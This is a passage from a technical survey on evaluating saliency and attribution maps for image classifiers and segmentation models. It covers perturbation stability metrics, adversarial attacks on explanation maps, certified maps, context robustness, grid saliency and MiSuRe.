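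The networks trained on random pixels are better evidence that sparse images contain a real signal. The choice of pixels did not depend on the image, and accuracy still reached 50% to 54%, which is about five times chance but far below 92%.

Whichever explanation is right, the sets reproduce the original model's predictions, so they are sufficient by definition. A test that rewards the smallest sufficient set will score speckles like these above the outline of an animal. Carter and colleagues consider that correct, and warn that a method biased towards tidy, familiar shapes can make a model look more sensible than it is. Kelly and Chockler don't claim that their sets are easier to interpret than other explanations.

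The size of the set can still provide information about the model. Correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets than misclassified ones at every confidence threshold. Confidence alone doesn't explain the difference, because the models were less confident about the images they misclassified, and lower confidence would normally mean that a model needs more pixels to reach the threshold.

Ensembles needed larger sets of pixels than their individual members, perhaps because a few pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for the others. The sets were also larger for networks trained with input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels. Input dropout lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary test images from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised its accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 69.4% to 75.5%. Networks trained this way have already seen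 images with missing pixels, so some of the tiny sets found for ordinary networks may reflect unusual responses to masked images rather than what those networks rely on in whole photographs.

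## Measuring robustness to small changes and to context

To test robustness, the tester changes the image, recomputes the attribution map and compares it with the original map. Changing all the pixels slightly tests perturbation stability. To test context robustness, the tester removes or replaces only what surrounds the highlighted pixels. An explanation method can pass either test and fail the other, so each needs its own score.

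### Comparing maps of nearly identical images

A perturbation stability test has four steps:

1. Compute the map of the original image and record the predicted class.
2. Make slightly changed copies of the image, for instance by adding random noise.
3. Discard any copy for which the model predicts a different class.
4. Compute a map for each remaining copy, explaining the same class, and measure how far it is from the original map.

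*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) follows this procedure with Gaussian noise and measures how similar the maps are with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses SSIM for images, but uses rank correlation for tabular data, whose features have no positions.

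The third step is necessary because a map should change when the prediction does. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) tests how maps respond to changes designed to alter the classifier's decision. In this test, a low correlation between the old and new maps counts in a method's favour. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require a robust method to produce similar maps for similar pairs of input and output, and different maps for different pairs. A method that met only the first requirement could give the same map to a photograph and to a doctored copy that the model misclassifies, which would hide the error.

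Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is a minimal condition. The probability of "cat" could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the class, so a careful tester also limits how much the target score may change.

Three formulas are common. In them, E(x) is the map for image x, x′ is a copy of x that passed the third step, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Each maximum is taken over all such copies.

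local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

maximum sensitivity = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

relative input stability = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

The last formula divides each pixel's change by its original value. Lower is better for all three, although the name of the last one suggests the opposite. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes two variants that replace the distance between the images with the distance between the network's internal representations or between its logits. With logits, a method gets a better score for the same change in the map if the model's output also changed.

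Take an image of two pixels, both with value 0.50, whose map is (1.0, 1.0). Two copies keep the predicted class.

| Copy | Its map | Distance between images | Distance between maps | Lipschitz ratio | Relative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.54) | (1.3, 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| (0.50, 0.51) | (1.0, 1.2) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 |

The local Lipschitz estimate is 20, maximum sensitivity is 0.5 and relative input stability is 10. The map changes more for the first copy, but the second copy has the larger change relative to its distance from the original. If the method multiplied all its scores by 100, the first two results would rise to 2,000 and 50, while the third would stay at 10. The first two measures are therefore comparable across methods only if the methods' maps have the same scale.

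The relative formula divides by zero wherever the original map is zero. This happens often with Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. Adding a small constant avoids the error, but pixels with almost no attribution can then dominate the result.

All three formulas use the worst copy, which a tester who tries 50 random copies will probably miss. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead averages the change over small random noise and converts it to a score that equals 1 if the map doesn't change. An average is easier to estimate and more relevant to camera noise, but it gives little information about what an attacker could do.

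### When the map should move

Some changes to an image should change the map in a predictable way. If a photograph moves ten pixels to the right, the map should move with it. The tester therefore has to shift the new map back before comparing it with the original.

Suppose the head in the toy cat image occupies two neighbouring pixels in a row, and the image moves one pixel to the right. A correct map moves too, so it shares only one pixel out of three with the old map, and the IoU is 0.33. After the tester shifts the new map back, the IoU is 1. A map that wrongly stayed in place would have an IoU of 1 before the tester shifts it and 0.33 afterwards. Real maps can't always match exactly after they are shifted back. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM grid is 16 pixels wide, so the map can follow a shift of five pixels only roughly. Rotations add another small error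 because turning a map back involves interpolating between pixels.

Adding a constant to every pixel value is harder to judge. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which this changed several kinds of map without changing the network's predictions, and they count it as a failure of stability. A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. If the model's score is 2x and the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, a black pixel (x = 0) gets an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. If we add 0.5 to the pixel and subtract 1 from the model's output to compensate, the score is still 0, but the attribution becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1.

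Whether this is an error depends on what a pixel value of zero should represent. The method treats zero as an absent pixel, so adding the constant made black pixels count as present. Someone who thinks black should always count as absent has to shift the method's reference value by the same constant. I expect most users don't know they have made this choice, which is a reason to run the test.

### Attacks on maps

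In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changes too faint to see could leave a prediction unchanged and drastically alter the map. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could also choose what the new map looks like. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, write the attack as a search for the image x that minimizes

λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ + λ₂ · ‖x − x₀‖ + λ₃ · ‖E(x) − T‖

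Here x₀ is the original image, f is the score of the predicted class and T is the map the attacker wants. The three terms keep the score the same, keep the image looking the same and bring the map closer to T. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their relative importance.

Sarpong and Commey explain why such images exist for networks built from ReLU functions. The output of these networks consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges, so a tiny step across an edge barely changes the prediction but can completely change a gradient map.

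For example, let the score be the larger of two pixel values, a and b. If a = 0.501 and b = 0.500, the gradient map marks only a. Raising b to 0.502 changes the score by 0.001, and the map now marks only b.

This makes the local Lipschitz estimate depend on how close together the sampled images happen to be. The map jumps by the same amount however close the two images are to the edge, so the ratio has no upper limit. Maximum sensitivity doesn't have this problem.

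It also complicates the usual interpretation of these attacks, that the maps are wrong. Both gradient maps in the example correctly show which pixel would change the score if it changed slightly. The instability comes from the model, and a method that hid it would describe the model less accurately. But a user who sees only one of the two maps would get a misleading idea of what matters, since both pixels are almost equally bright.

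Later attacks showed the same problem in other models and methods. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked three kinds of map for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. On average, the model's confidence in its original class changed by less than 5%, except at the stronger settings, where the change could exceed 10%. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) showed that an attacker can steer the maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without changing its predictions. Gan and colleagues also describe an attack that changes the prediction while keeping the map close to the original. Those maps would get a good stability score if the tester skipped the third step.

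### Training networks for stable maps

Most defences try to make the gradient change more slowly as the image changes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target score, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient map by about H · δ. The size of this change is therefore at most about the size of δ multiplied by the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, which measures how sharply the score curves.

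Researchers have reduced this curvature by replacing ReLU with a smooth function, penalizing curvature during training, and training on adversarial images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report that the last two methods slow training by about a factor of four. They propose using a larger learning rate (the size of the steps in training) instead. Large steps tend to move the network out of sharply curved regions of its parameter space, and they prove, under idealized assumptions, that the resulting network also curves less as the image changes.

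The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A larger learning rate made gradient maps more stable with almost no extra training time, while an explicit curvature penalty gave the best accuracy but took about four times as long to train. The maps explain log-probabilities, which fit the theory better than logits do, so the proof doesn't directly cover ordinary logit maps.

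The method often fails for maps made from attention weights. These weights come from a softmax and add up to one, and an attack can change the map more if the model can concentrate them. With two patches, moving all the attention from one to the other changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the model could not exceed a 60–40 split, the distance would be at most 0.28. Large learning rates allow attention to become more concentrated, so they can make attention maps less stable even as they make gradient maps more stable.

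Mehrpanah and colleagues confirmed the cause by replacing softmax attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to one, which restored the benefit. They present this as a controlled check, not a recommended design. The two-patch example also shows why stable attention isn't always useful, since perfectly even attention would be perfectly stable but wouldn't indicate where the evidence is.

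*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of training for stable maps in general: it can preserve the shape of the explanation without ensuring that the model uses the right features. For example, a network trained this way could consistently highlight the litter box.

### A statistical test for each pixel

Another approach leaves the network alone and combines the maps of many noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. But SmoothGrad's average doesn't show which pixels are uncertain, and a few extreme maps can distort it. Gan and colleagues work with the median instead, in a method called MeTFA:

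1. Add random noise to the image N times and compute a map for each copy.
2. Choose a threshold h that separates important pixels from unimportant ones.
3. For each pixel, count how many of the N maps give it a score of at least h.
4. Call the pixel significantly important if a count that high would be unlikely with a true median of h or less.

The last step works like testing a coin for bias. If the median is h, each map has an even chance of scoring the pixel above h. With ten maps, the chance of nine or more scores above h is 11/1,024, or about 1%, and the chance of eight or more is 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a pixel therefore needs at least nine of its ten scores to be above h. The test doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, so it is valid even for ten maps.

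But it is valid for only one pixel at a time, and a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 of them. If every pixel's median were exactly at the threshold, about 539 would pass by chance. Gan and colleagues chose not to correct for this because doing so would require many more maps. That's defensible for a picture that people will view as a whole, but an isolated "significant" pixel doesn't mean much.

The same sampling gives a confidence interval for each pixel's median, and averaging only the scores inside the interval gives a smoothed map. Gan and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of each pixel's score over ten noisy copies, averaged over the pixels of 100 ImageNet photographs. For RISE, a method that covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes, smoothing with Gaussian noise reduced instability from 0.116 to 0.050, averaged over three types of noise.

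Some of that instability came from the explanation methods themselves rather than from the noise in the image. RISE uses random masks, so it gives a slightly different map each time it runs on the same photograph, and LIME has the same problem. A tester should first run such methods twice on the unchanged image. Otherwise the stability score will partly depend on how many masks the tester used.

For plain gradient maps, smoothing over 50 copies cut the instability by about 74%. Most of this reduction seems to come from combining many maps, not from taking their median. When the input was noisy, the median version was only 5% to 11% more stable than SmoothGrad.

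Gan and colleagues also tested the smoothed maps against attackers, including some who knew about the smoothing and optimized against it. The table shows the average per-pixel difference between the resulting map and the attacker's target over 100 images, so higher values mean a better defense. The MASK method searches for a small region that the prediction depends on.

| Map | No smoothing | Smoothing | Smoothing, attacker adapts |
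|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Smoothing helped in every case, but only slightly for MASK, and for CAM the adapted attack undid more than half of the improvement. These distances show that the attacker missed the target, but not that the map returned to its state before the attack, which is what the user needs.

### Certified maps

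A defence that works against existing attacks may fail against later ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes this as a common pattern in the much larger literature on attacks against predictions, where stronger or better-tuned attacks have repeatedly weakened published defences. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every change up to a stated size.

The first certificates for maps, from Levine and colleagues in 2019, gave a lower limit on how many of the top-scoring pixels would stay the same. This single number for a whole image doesn't show which pixels a user can rely on. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. The method makes 100 noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each, and turns each map into a mask of its top K% of pixels. It certifies a pixel as important if the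 pixel's true probability of being in the top K% under this noise is above 0.75, and as unimportant if its probability of being outside the top K% is above 0.75. Otherwise, it abstains.

The certified result then holds for any change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.10

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, not with certainty. It also covers the vote over noisy copies and not the original map, which can still change as much as before.

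A certificate with a radius of 0.10 is a strong statement, but it covers only very small changes to the image. The radius limits the total change over all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image. If those values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each can move by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of one step on the usual 256-level scale. Random noise of up to 0.1 per value, which a classifier usually tolerates, adds up to a total change of about 22.

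Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. They computed each map both at the pixels and at the network's last spatial layer. At the pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), while the other gradient-based methods had almost none. Nearly all methods did better at the last layer, where maps are coarser.

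The share of certified pixels is easy to misread when K is small, because even a method that outputs pure noise can get a high share. At K = 5%, each pixel would be outside the top 5% in about 95 of the 100 maps, so nearly every pixel would be certified as unimportant. At K = 50%, almost none would be. For K below 25%, only the pixels certified as important are good evidence of stability.

To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid, asked for an explanation of one class and measured what share of the important pixels fell in the matching photograph. LRP, RISE and Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image, were nearly perfect at K = 10%. (Results at K = 50% can't look as good, since half the grid doesn't fit inside a quarter of it.)

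A location check is needed because a method can be stable without highlighting the right photograph. At the last layer, the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation were among the most stable methods, but the pixels they marked as important fell in the right photograph about as often as expected by chance. On ResNet-18, they produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image.

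Certificates can also determine the explanation itself. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) proposes a method that uses a verifier to find which features satisfy a robustness property of the prediction, then presents those features as the explanation. The paper contrasts this with computing an ordinary gradient map and then proving that the map stays stable under small changes.

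### Stable maps that don't depend on the model

A map can be stable because it depends on the image and not on the network. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this in 2018, the model randomization check:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
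4. Compare each new map with the original.

A random network has not learned to recognize cats, so the map should change a great deal, but for many methods it didn't. Gan and colleagues report that the maps kept highlighting edges, much like an edge detector. Poolpol and colleagues add that some maps were also insensitive to the labels. To test this, researchers train a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and check whether its maps differ from those of the first.

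Schuster and Boge treat the result as a violation of their second requirement, that different models should get different maps. An edge detector would score very well on perturbation stability because faint noise hardly moves the outline of a cat. But it would produce exactly the same map for the trained network and the random one, and so fail the check. Running the check first prevents such a method from ranking first in a stability comparison.

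Passing is weaker evidence, since a map of random numbers also changes when the weights do. Failing also needs interpretation. A method that multiplies its scores by pixel values will show traces of the picture even if the scores are random, and a tester who compares maps by SSIM may mistake these traces for stability. Comparing the scores before the multiplication avoids this. Lobet and Chiaromonte note that Grad-CAM, their baseline, passes basic checks of this kind.

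Nielsen and colleagues note that a map's consistency doesn't show how important its pixels are to the model. They add that networks trained to resist noise tend to produce more stable maps, so a stability score, like a meaningfulness score, partly measures the network.

### Changing the surroundings

Tests of robustness to context make larger changes in fewer places. The tester computes the map, changes only the parts of the image that the map doesn't highlight, confirms that the prediction is the same, then computes a new map and compares the two. The tester can mask the surroundings or replace them by placing the highlighted object on the background of another photograph.

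In the toy cat image, masking the litter box lowers the score from 3.5 to 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the model still outputs "cat". The formula doesn't determine how each method's explanation changes, so we assume that the method behind P now marks only the head, C no longer includes the box, and H and W stay the same.

| Map | Highlighted before | Highlighted after | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Head and body | Head | 0.5 |
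| H | Head | Head | 1.0 |
| C | Head and box | Head | 0.5 |
| W | Everything | Everything | 1.0 |

P highlighted only the cat and had a perfect meaningfulness score, but the method could not find the cat's body without the litter box. The original map does not show this dependence.

C has the same IoU but hasn't failed. It highlighted the box, so masking the box removed part of the explanation, and a good map should stop highlighting something that is no longer there. Testing C's context robustness would require masking the body or the background instead. W has no surroundings to change, so its perfect score does not measure its context robustness, and it still highlights the box after the box is gone. The IoU from this test is therefore informative only for maps that did not highlight the changed region, and it is best to report the size of the map beside it.

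P's failure could still reflect a change in the model rather than a fault in the method. If the model had counted the body only when a litter box was visible, removing the box would have made the body irrelevant, and a correct map would have dropped it. The tester can check this by hiding the body with and without the box. In the toy model, hiding the body lowers the score by 1 both times, from 3.5 to 2.5 with the box and from 1.5 to 0.5 without it. The body mattered just as much after the change, so the method behind P is at fault. In a real network, where parts of an image often interact, a drop in IoU without this check could mean either that the method is unreliable or that the model's reasoning changed.

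Swapping backgrounds avoids large black areas, but the new background adds evidence of its own, and the cut edge around the object may affect the network. It helps to use several backgrounds and report the worst result as well as the average. It also helps to include a control in which the new background comes from a similar photograph, such as another picture with a litter box. If the map changes as much in the control as it does on a background without a box, the change is probably due to the cut edge rather than the missing context.

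Lobet and Chiaromonte use the accuracy shift from recursive prediction to indicate both context robustness and sufficiency. They say context robustness needs more study, and suggest examining whether adversarial training or more varied training images would make explanations more stable in unfamiliar settings.

### The recursive feedback loss

Lobet and Chiaromonte also offer a way to train for context robustness. The feedback version of their PiNet adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

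feedback loss = ‖π(x) − π(π(x) · x)‖

The network computes a map π(x), multiplies the image by that map pixel by pixel and computes a second map from the product. The penalty is the distance between the two maps. The multiplication darkens the pixels that the first map left out, so if the network needed the litter box to find the cat, the second map will differ from the first. If the method behind P responded to the darkened image as it did to the masked box, its first map would have four pixels with the value 1 and its second map would have two, so the distance between them would be √2, or about 1.41.

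This loss is zero if the map is 1 everywhere, because multiplying the image by 1 leaves it unchanged and the network produces the same map again. It is also zero if the map is the same for every image, whatever its values.

The prediction loss discourages these solutions. On ToyShapes, a map of ones would make the PiNet's prediction depend only on the image's total brightness, which isn't enough to tell whether the image contains a triangle. But the network can lower the penalty without highlighting everything, either by highlighting the context it uses or by no longer using it. Both are improvements under Lobet and Chiaromonte's definition, which rules out only reliance on what the map doesn't highlight. Highlighting the context lowers the true abstraction rate, however, so the two numbers need to be read together.

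Their evidence that the penalty works is that accuracy shifts less in the feedback version, but the shift can't separate robustness from sufficiency. If a PiNet's accuracy falls after multiplication, the maps may have marked too little of each object, such as only the tail of a cat. Or they may have marked the whole cat, which would have been enough, but the network couldn't produce the same map again without the litter box.

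For Grad-CAM, the accuracy shift doesn't measure robustness, because the ordinary network classifies the multiplied image without computing a second map. To test context robustness for both kinds of method, the tester has to compute that second map and report its distance from the first, along with the share of predictions that stayed the same.

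## Applying the three measurements to segmentation models

A segmentation model's output looks like an attribution map. If a model labels exactly the cat's four pixels "cat" in the toy image, its output is identical to map P. This makes segmentation explanations hard to test, because a method can score well just by copying the output it is supposed to explain.

It is also less clear what a good explanation of a segmentation would look like. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, ask whether an explanation map should mark the whole object, only its boundary, or something outside it that influenced the model. They consider these maps most useful when the segmentation is wrong.

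### Choosing the target score

Since a separate map for every output pixel would be impractical, most methods explain the summed logits of class c over a chosen set of pixels A:

target score = Σ z_c(i, j), over all pixels (i, j) in A

Every pixel in A counts equally in this sum, and most of them are usually well inside the object. A square object 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels, of which only 396 are on its edge. A map for the whole square mostly explains why the model labelled the inside as it did. To find out why the model put the boundary where it did, a tester could make A a thin band along it.

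The sum also excludes everything outside A. Suppose a tester masks part of the toy image and the model now labels all 16 pixels "cat", but the logits at the cat's four pixels don't change. The sum stays the same even though the segmentation is now useless.

Another option is to compare the new mask with the mask that the model originally predicted. IoU works for this, and so does the closely related Dice score:

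Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the first mask + area of the second mask)

In the example, Dice is 2 × 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.4, so it detects the spillover. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) uses both scores this way for MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, comparing the segmentation of a partly covered scan with that of the original scan.

Overlap changes only when pixels change class, so it can miss a large loss of confidence. Gipiškis and colleagues describe experiments in which covering parts of an image changed the scores of segmentation models less than those of classifiers. A summed logit would reflect a loss of confidence that overlap misses, so the two targets are worth reporting together.

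For any target, the set of pixels A should stay fixed while the image changes. If the tester recomputes A from each new prediction, the maps before and after the change explain different pixels.

### Maps that copy the mask

Seg-Grad-CAM applies Grad-CAM to the summed logits but does not specify which layer to use. Vinogradova and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it on a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid, called the bottleneck, and then builds a full-size mask from it. Layers near the start gave maps of edges. After the bottleneck, the maps looked more like the predicted mask as the layers got closer to the output.

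The bottleneck maps were more informative. When Vinogradova and colleagues generated an explanation for "sky" in a street scene, the map mostly highlighted a tree. This map would get a very low meaningfulness score against a mask of the sky, but it suggests that the network may use trees to find the sky, which a user couldn't learn from the segmentation.

Some later work still uses the late layers. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses feature maps from the final decoder layer to explain the logits inside the predicted mask of a polyp, a growth in the bowel. Its stated aim is to highlight what contributes to the segmentation rather than background artefacts. But so close to the output, the network has already turned most of the evidence into a mask, so the map will probably show the polyp even if the network relied on something else to find it.

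No choice of layer is perfect. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) point out in *MiSuRe is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* that the bottleneck summarizes the image but isn't solely responsible for the output, while the last layer determines the output but doesn't summarize the image.

Seg-Grad-CAM can also highlight places that had no influence on A. The set A affects only the weight of each feature map, and the method then adds up the weighted maps over the entire image. If A is the car on the left, a feature map that responds to wheels will also highlight the car on the right. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) addresses this with a variant based on HiResCAM, which keeps the gradient at each position instead of averaging it over the grid.

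A useful control is to score the predicted mask as if it were an attribution map. If the model segments buildings with an IoU of 0.89, the mask gets a meaningfulness IoU of 0.89. It is also about as stable as the model's predictions, and it may well pass a sufficiency test because it keeps the whole object. The model randomization check doesn't rule it out either, because a network with random weights predicts a different mask.

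### Grid saliency and context

A better way to expose a copied mask is to ask about evidence outside the object. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a method for this. The user picks a region R, normally the object, and grid saliency searches for the smallest visible area that preserves the model's score there. It minimizes

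loss = λ · (size of the map) + average over R of max(original score − new score, 0)

The second term penalizes a fall in the class score at each pixel of R but not a rise. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small maps.

In the context version, the object always stays visible and the search can reveal only its surroundings. Suppose the toy model's score is the score of the cat region. The cat alone scores 1.5 and the full image scores 3.5. Revealing the litter box restores the missing 2 points, so with a small enough λ the context map marks only the box. If the object needs no context, the map is empty.

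Hoyer and colleagues tested this by deliberately biasing the training data. They put handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the top half and another in the bottom half, then trained networks to segment the digits. In the biased datasets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. Networks trained on these datasets segmented that digit worse on unbiased test images, which confirmed that they had learned to rely on the texture.

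A correct context map should therefore concentrate on the half with that texture. Grid saliency put more than 90% of its context attribution there, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients put about 50% there, the level expected by chance. Integrated gradients gave high context scores to both biased and unbiased digits, so a user would struggle to tell them apart.

This is one of the better tests for segmentation explanations because an explanation that only copies the mask can't pass it. It is also an easy case, with only two halves to choose between and grid saliency maps of 4 by 4 cells. The grid is deliberately coarse to make it harder for the search to find odd patterns of visible pixels that happen to raise the score.

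On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, Hoyer and colleagues measured which objects the context maps marked. For riders that the network labelled correctly, 22% of the context attribution fell on bicycles and 11% on buildings. For riders that it mistook for pedestrians, 10% fell on bicycles and 24% on buildings. Bicycles also received more of the attribution when the network mistook pedestrians for riders (18%) than when it labelled pedestrians correctly (3%).

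These percentages partly reflect what is in the photographs, since the network may mislabel riders mainly when their bicycles are hidden. Removing the context gives stronger evidence. In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as "horse", and the context map marked part of the surroundings. With the context removed, the network labelled the cow correctly.

Grid saliency measures how much the model depends on context, not how much the explanation does, so these experiments didn't test context robustness.

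### MiSuRe and minimal regions

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", uses overlap with the original mask as its target. Unlike the context version of grid saliency, it can hide parts of the object, so it can test whether the model needs all of it. Hasany and colleagues use two stages:

1. Black out everything except the pixels that the model labelled as the object.
2. Run the model again and compute the Dice score between the new mask and the original one.
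3. If the score is 0.9 or lower, widen the visible area by about three pixels on every side and repeat step 2. Once the score is above 0.9, the visible area is the "sufficient region".
4. Starting from this region, adjust the visibility of each pixel over 100 rounds to minimize the loss below. The result is the approximate minimally sufficient region.

loss = λ · (average visibility) + γ · (roughness of the map) + (1 − Dice)

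The Dice term covers both the object and the background, with twice the weight on the object. The first stage requires close agreement, since its Dice threshold of 0.9 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.82. The second stage has no such threshold, so agreement can drop somewhat if the region becomes smaller.

Hasany and colleagues compared MiSuRe with Seg-Grad-CAM, applied at the bottleneck or a comparable layer, and with RISE, the random-mask method, adapted to use Dice scores. On the synthetic Triangle dataset, models must segment only the three items of clothing that form a triangle. Synapse contains abdominal CT scans, and COCO contains everyday photographs. The table gives the Dice score with only the highlighted pixels visible, and then the highlighted area as a multiple of the object's area. The numbers in the headings are thresholds.

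| Dataset and model | Seg-Grad-CAM, 0.05 | RISE, 0.2 | RISE, 0.4 | MiSuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, U-Net | 0.67 / 27 | 1.00 / 26 | 0.98 / 5.8 | 0.97 / 0.63 |
| Synapse, U-Net | 0.43 / 254 | 0.94 / 319 | 0.66 / 121 | 0.80 / 11 |
| Synapse, TransUNet | 0.10 / 89 | 0.92 / 300 | 0.60 / 118 | 0.78 / 13 |
| COCO, DeepLabv3 | 0.69 / 5.5 | 0.88 / 9.2 | 0.64 / 3.0 | 0.81 / 0.22 |

RISE at the lower threshold has the best Dice scores, but the area it highlights averages up to 319 times the object's area, partly because small organs produce very large ratios. At the higher threshold, MiSuRe beats RISE on both measures on Synapse and COCO. Seg-Grad-CAM does badly, especially on TransUNet, which is partly a transformer. MiSuRe takes about 3.4 seconds per image, compared with 52 for RISE and less than 0.1 for Seg-Grad-CAM.

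MiSuRe had an advantage in the comparison because it directly optimizes the Dice score and the size of the region. The comparison shows that MiSuRe can find small regions that preserve the mask, which RISE and Seg-Grad-CAM aren't designed to do.

The DeepLabv3 model needed an area only about a fifth the size of the object. The visible pixels were often along the object's outline, and Hasany and colleagues suggest that models rely heavily on outlines in everyday photographs. On the CT scans, the maps covered more of the organs and included some of their surroundings, possibly because the two have similar textures.

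But the size of the region depends heavily on the settings. With a mask of 224 by 224 cells, the COCO regions averaged 0.22 times the object's area. At 112 by 112, they averaged 1.58 times, with almost the same Dice score. The claim that the model needs only part of the object therefore holds only for the finest mask. That mask also gives the optimizer the most freedom to find odd patterns like those Hoyer and colleagues used a coarse grid to avoid. Lowering the optimizer's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 enlarged the COCO regions to 3.48 times the object's area and reduced the Dice score to 0.58.

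Another problem is that cutting an object out along its predicted boundary and placing it on black shows the model the mask it is supposed to predict. The model may only have to trace the edge of the cut-out, whereas in classification the silhouette is just a clue to the class. Filling the cut-out with a flat colour would be a good way to check here too whether the outline alone is enough.

Smaller objects needed more widening and relatively larger regions on both COCO and Synapse. Geometry explains part of this. Adding three pixels on every side makes a square 10 pixels wide about two and a half times as large, but a square 100 pixels wide only 12% larger. A boundary error of one pixel also lowers the Dice score much more for a small object.

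Hasany and colleagues also used MiSuRe to predict bad segmentations. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's mask would reach a Dice score of 0.9 against the expert's mask. The classifier used three numbers: how many times step 3 widened the area, the final Dice score and the relative size of the region. Its scores ranged from 0.72 for the pancreas to 0.98 for the left kidney, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

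These are much better results than Chapagai and colleagues got when they used heatmaps to flag a chest X-ray classifier's errors. However, all three numbers may depend on the size of the object, and small organs are generally harder to segment. A classifier given only the size of the predicted mask might do nearly as well, and Hasany and colleagues didn't include one for comparison.

### Hiding and keeping parts of building images

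*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation* (Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour, 2026) tests six variants of CAM on a model that finds buildings in remote-sensing images. All six build their heatmaps from the network's feature maps. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM weight the feature maps by gradients. Ablation-CAM switches each feature map off and measures the effect, while Score-CAM uses each one to mask the image and measures the resulting score. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern that the feature maps share.

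Hammoud and colleagues turned each map into a mask at a threshold of 0.4. They ran the model once with the highlighted pixels removed and once with only those pixels kept. They compared the results with the annotated buildings rather than the original prediction, which makes little difference because the original prediction had an IoU of 0.89.

The first column of numbers below shows how much removing the highlighted pixels reduced the share of building pixels that the model found. The other columns are for the keep-only test, with precision (the share of pixels labelled "building" that were buildings) and IoU recomputed from the pixel counts. The last row is a control that labels every pixel "building".

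| Map | Drop after removal (points) | True positives | False positives | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | – | 49,431 | 2,886 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Score-CAM | 44.5 | 39,505 | 95,918 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.6 | 25,067 | 84,419 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.5 | 25,871 | 123,876 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.9 | 28,948 | 152,690 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.9 | 27,938 | 148,112 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
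| Ablation-CAM | 8.0 | 27,003 | 141,878 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| "Building" everywhere | – | 52,821 | 209,323 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The counts add up to 262,144 pixels, the size of one 512 by 512 image, so they describe either a single image or an average per image. Hammoud and colleagues do not report how much the results varied.

Score-CAM comes first in both tests, and the paper concludes that it is the most reliable method. The keep-only result seems good only on true positives, which fell from 49,431 to 39,505 (80% of the original). False positives rose from 2,886 to 95,918, and the model labelled about half the image "building", although buildings cover a fifth of it.

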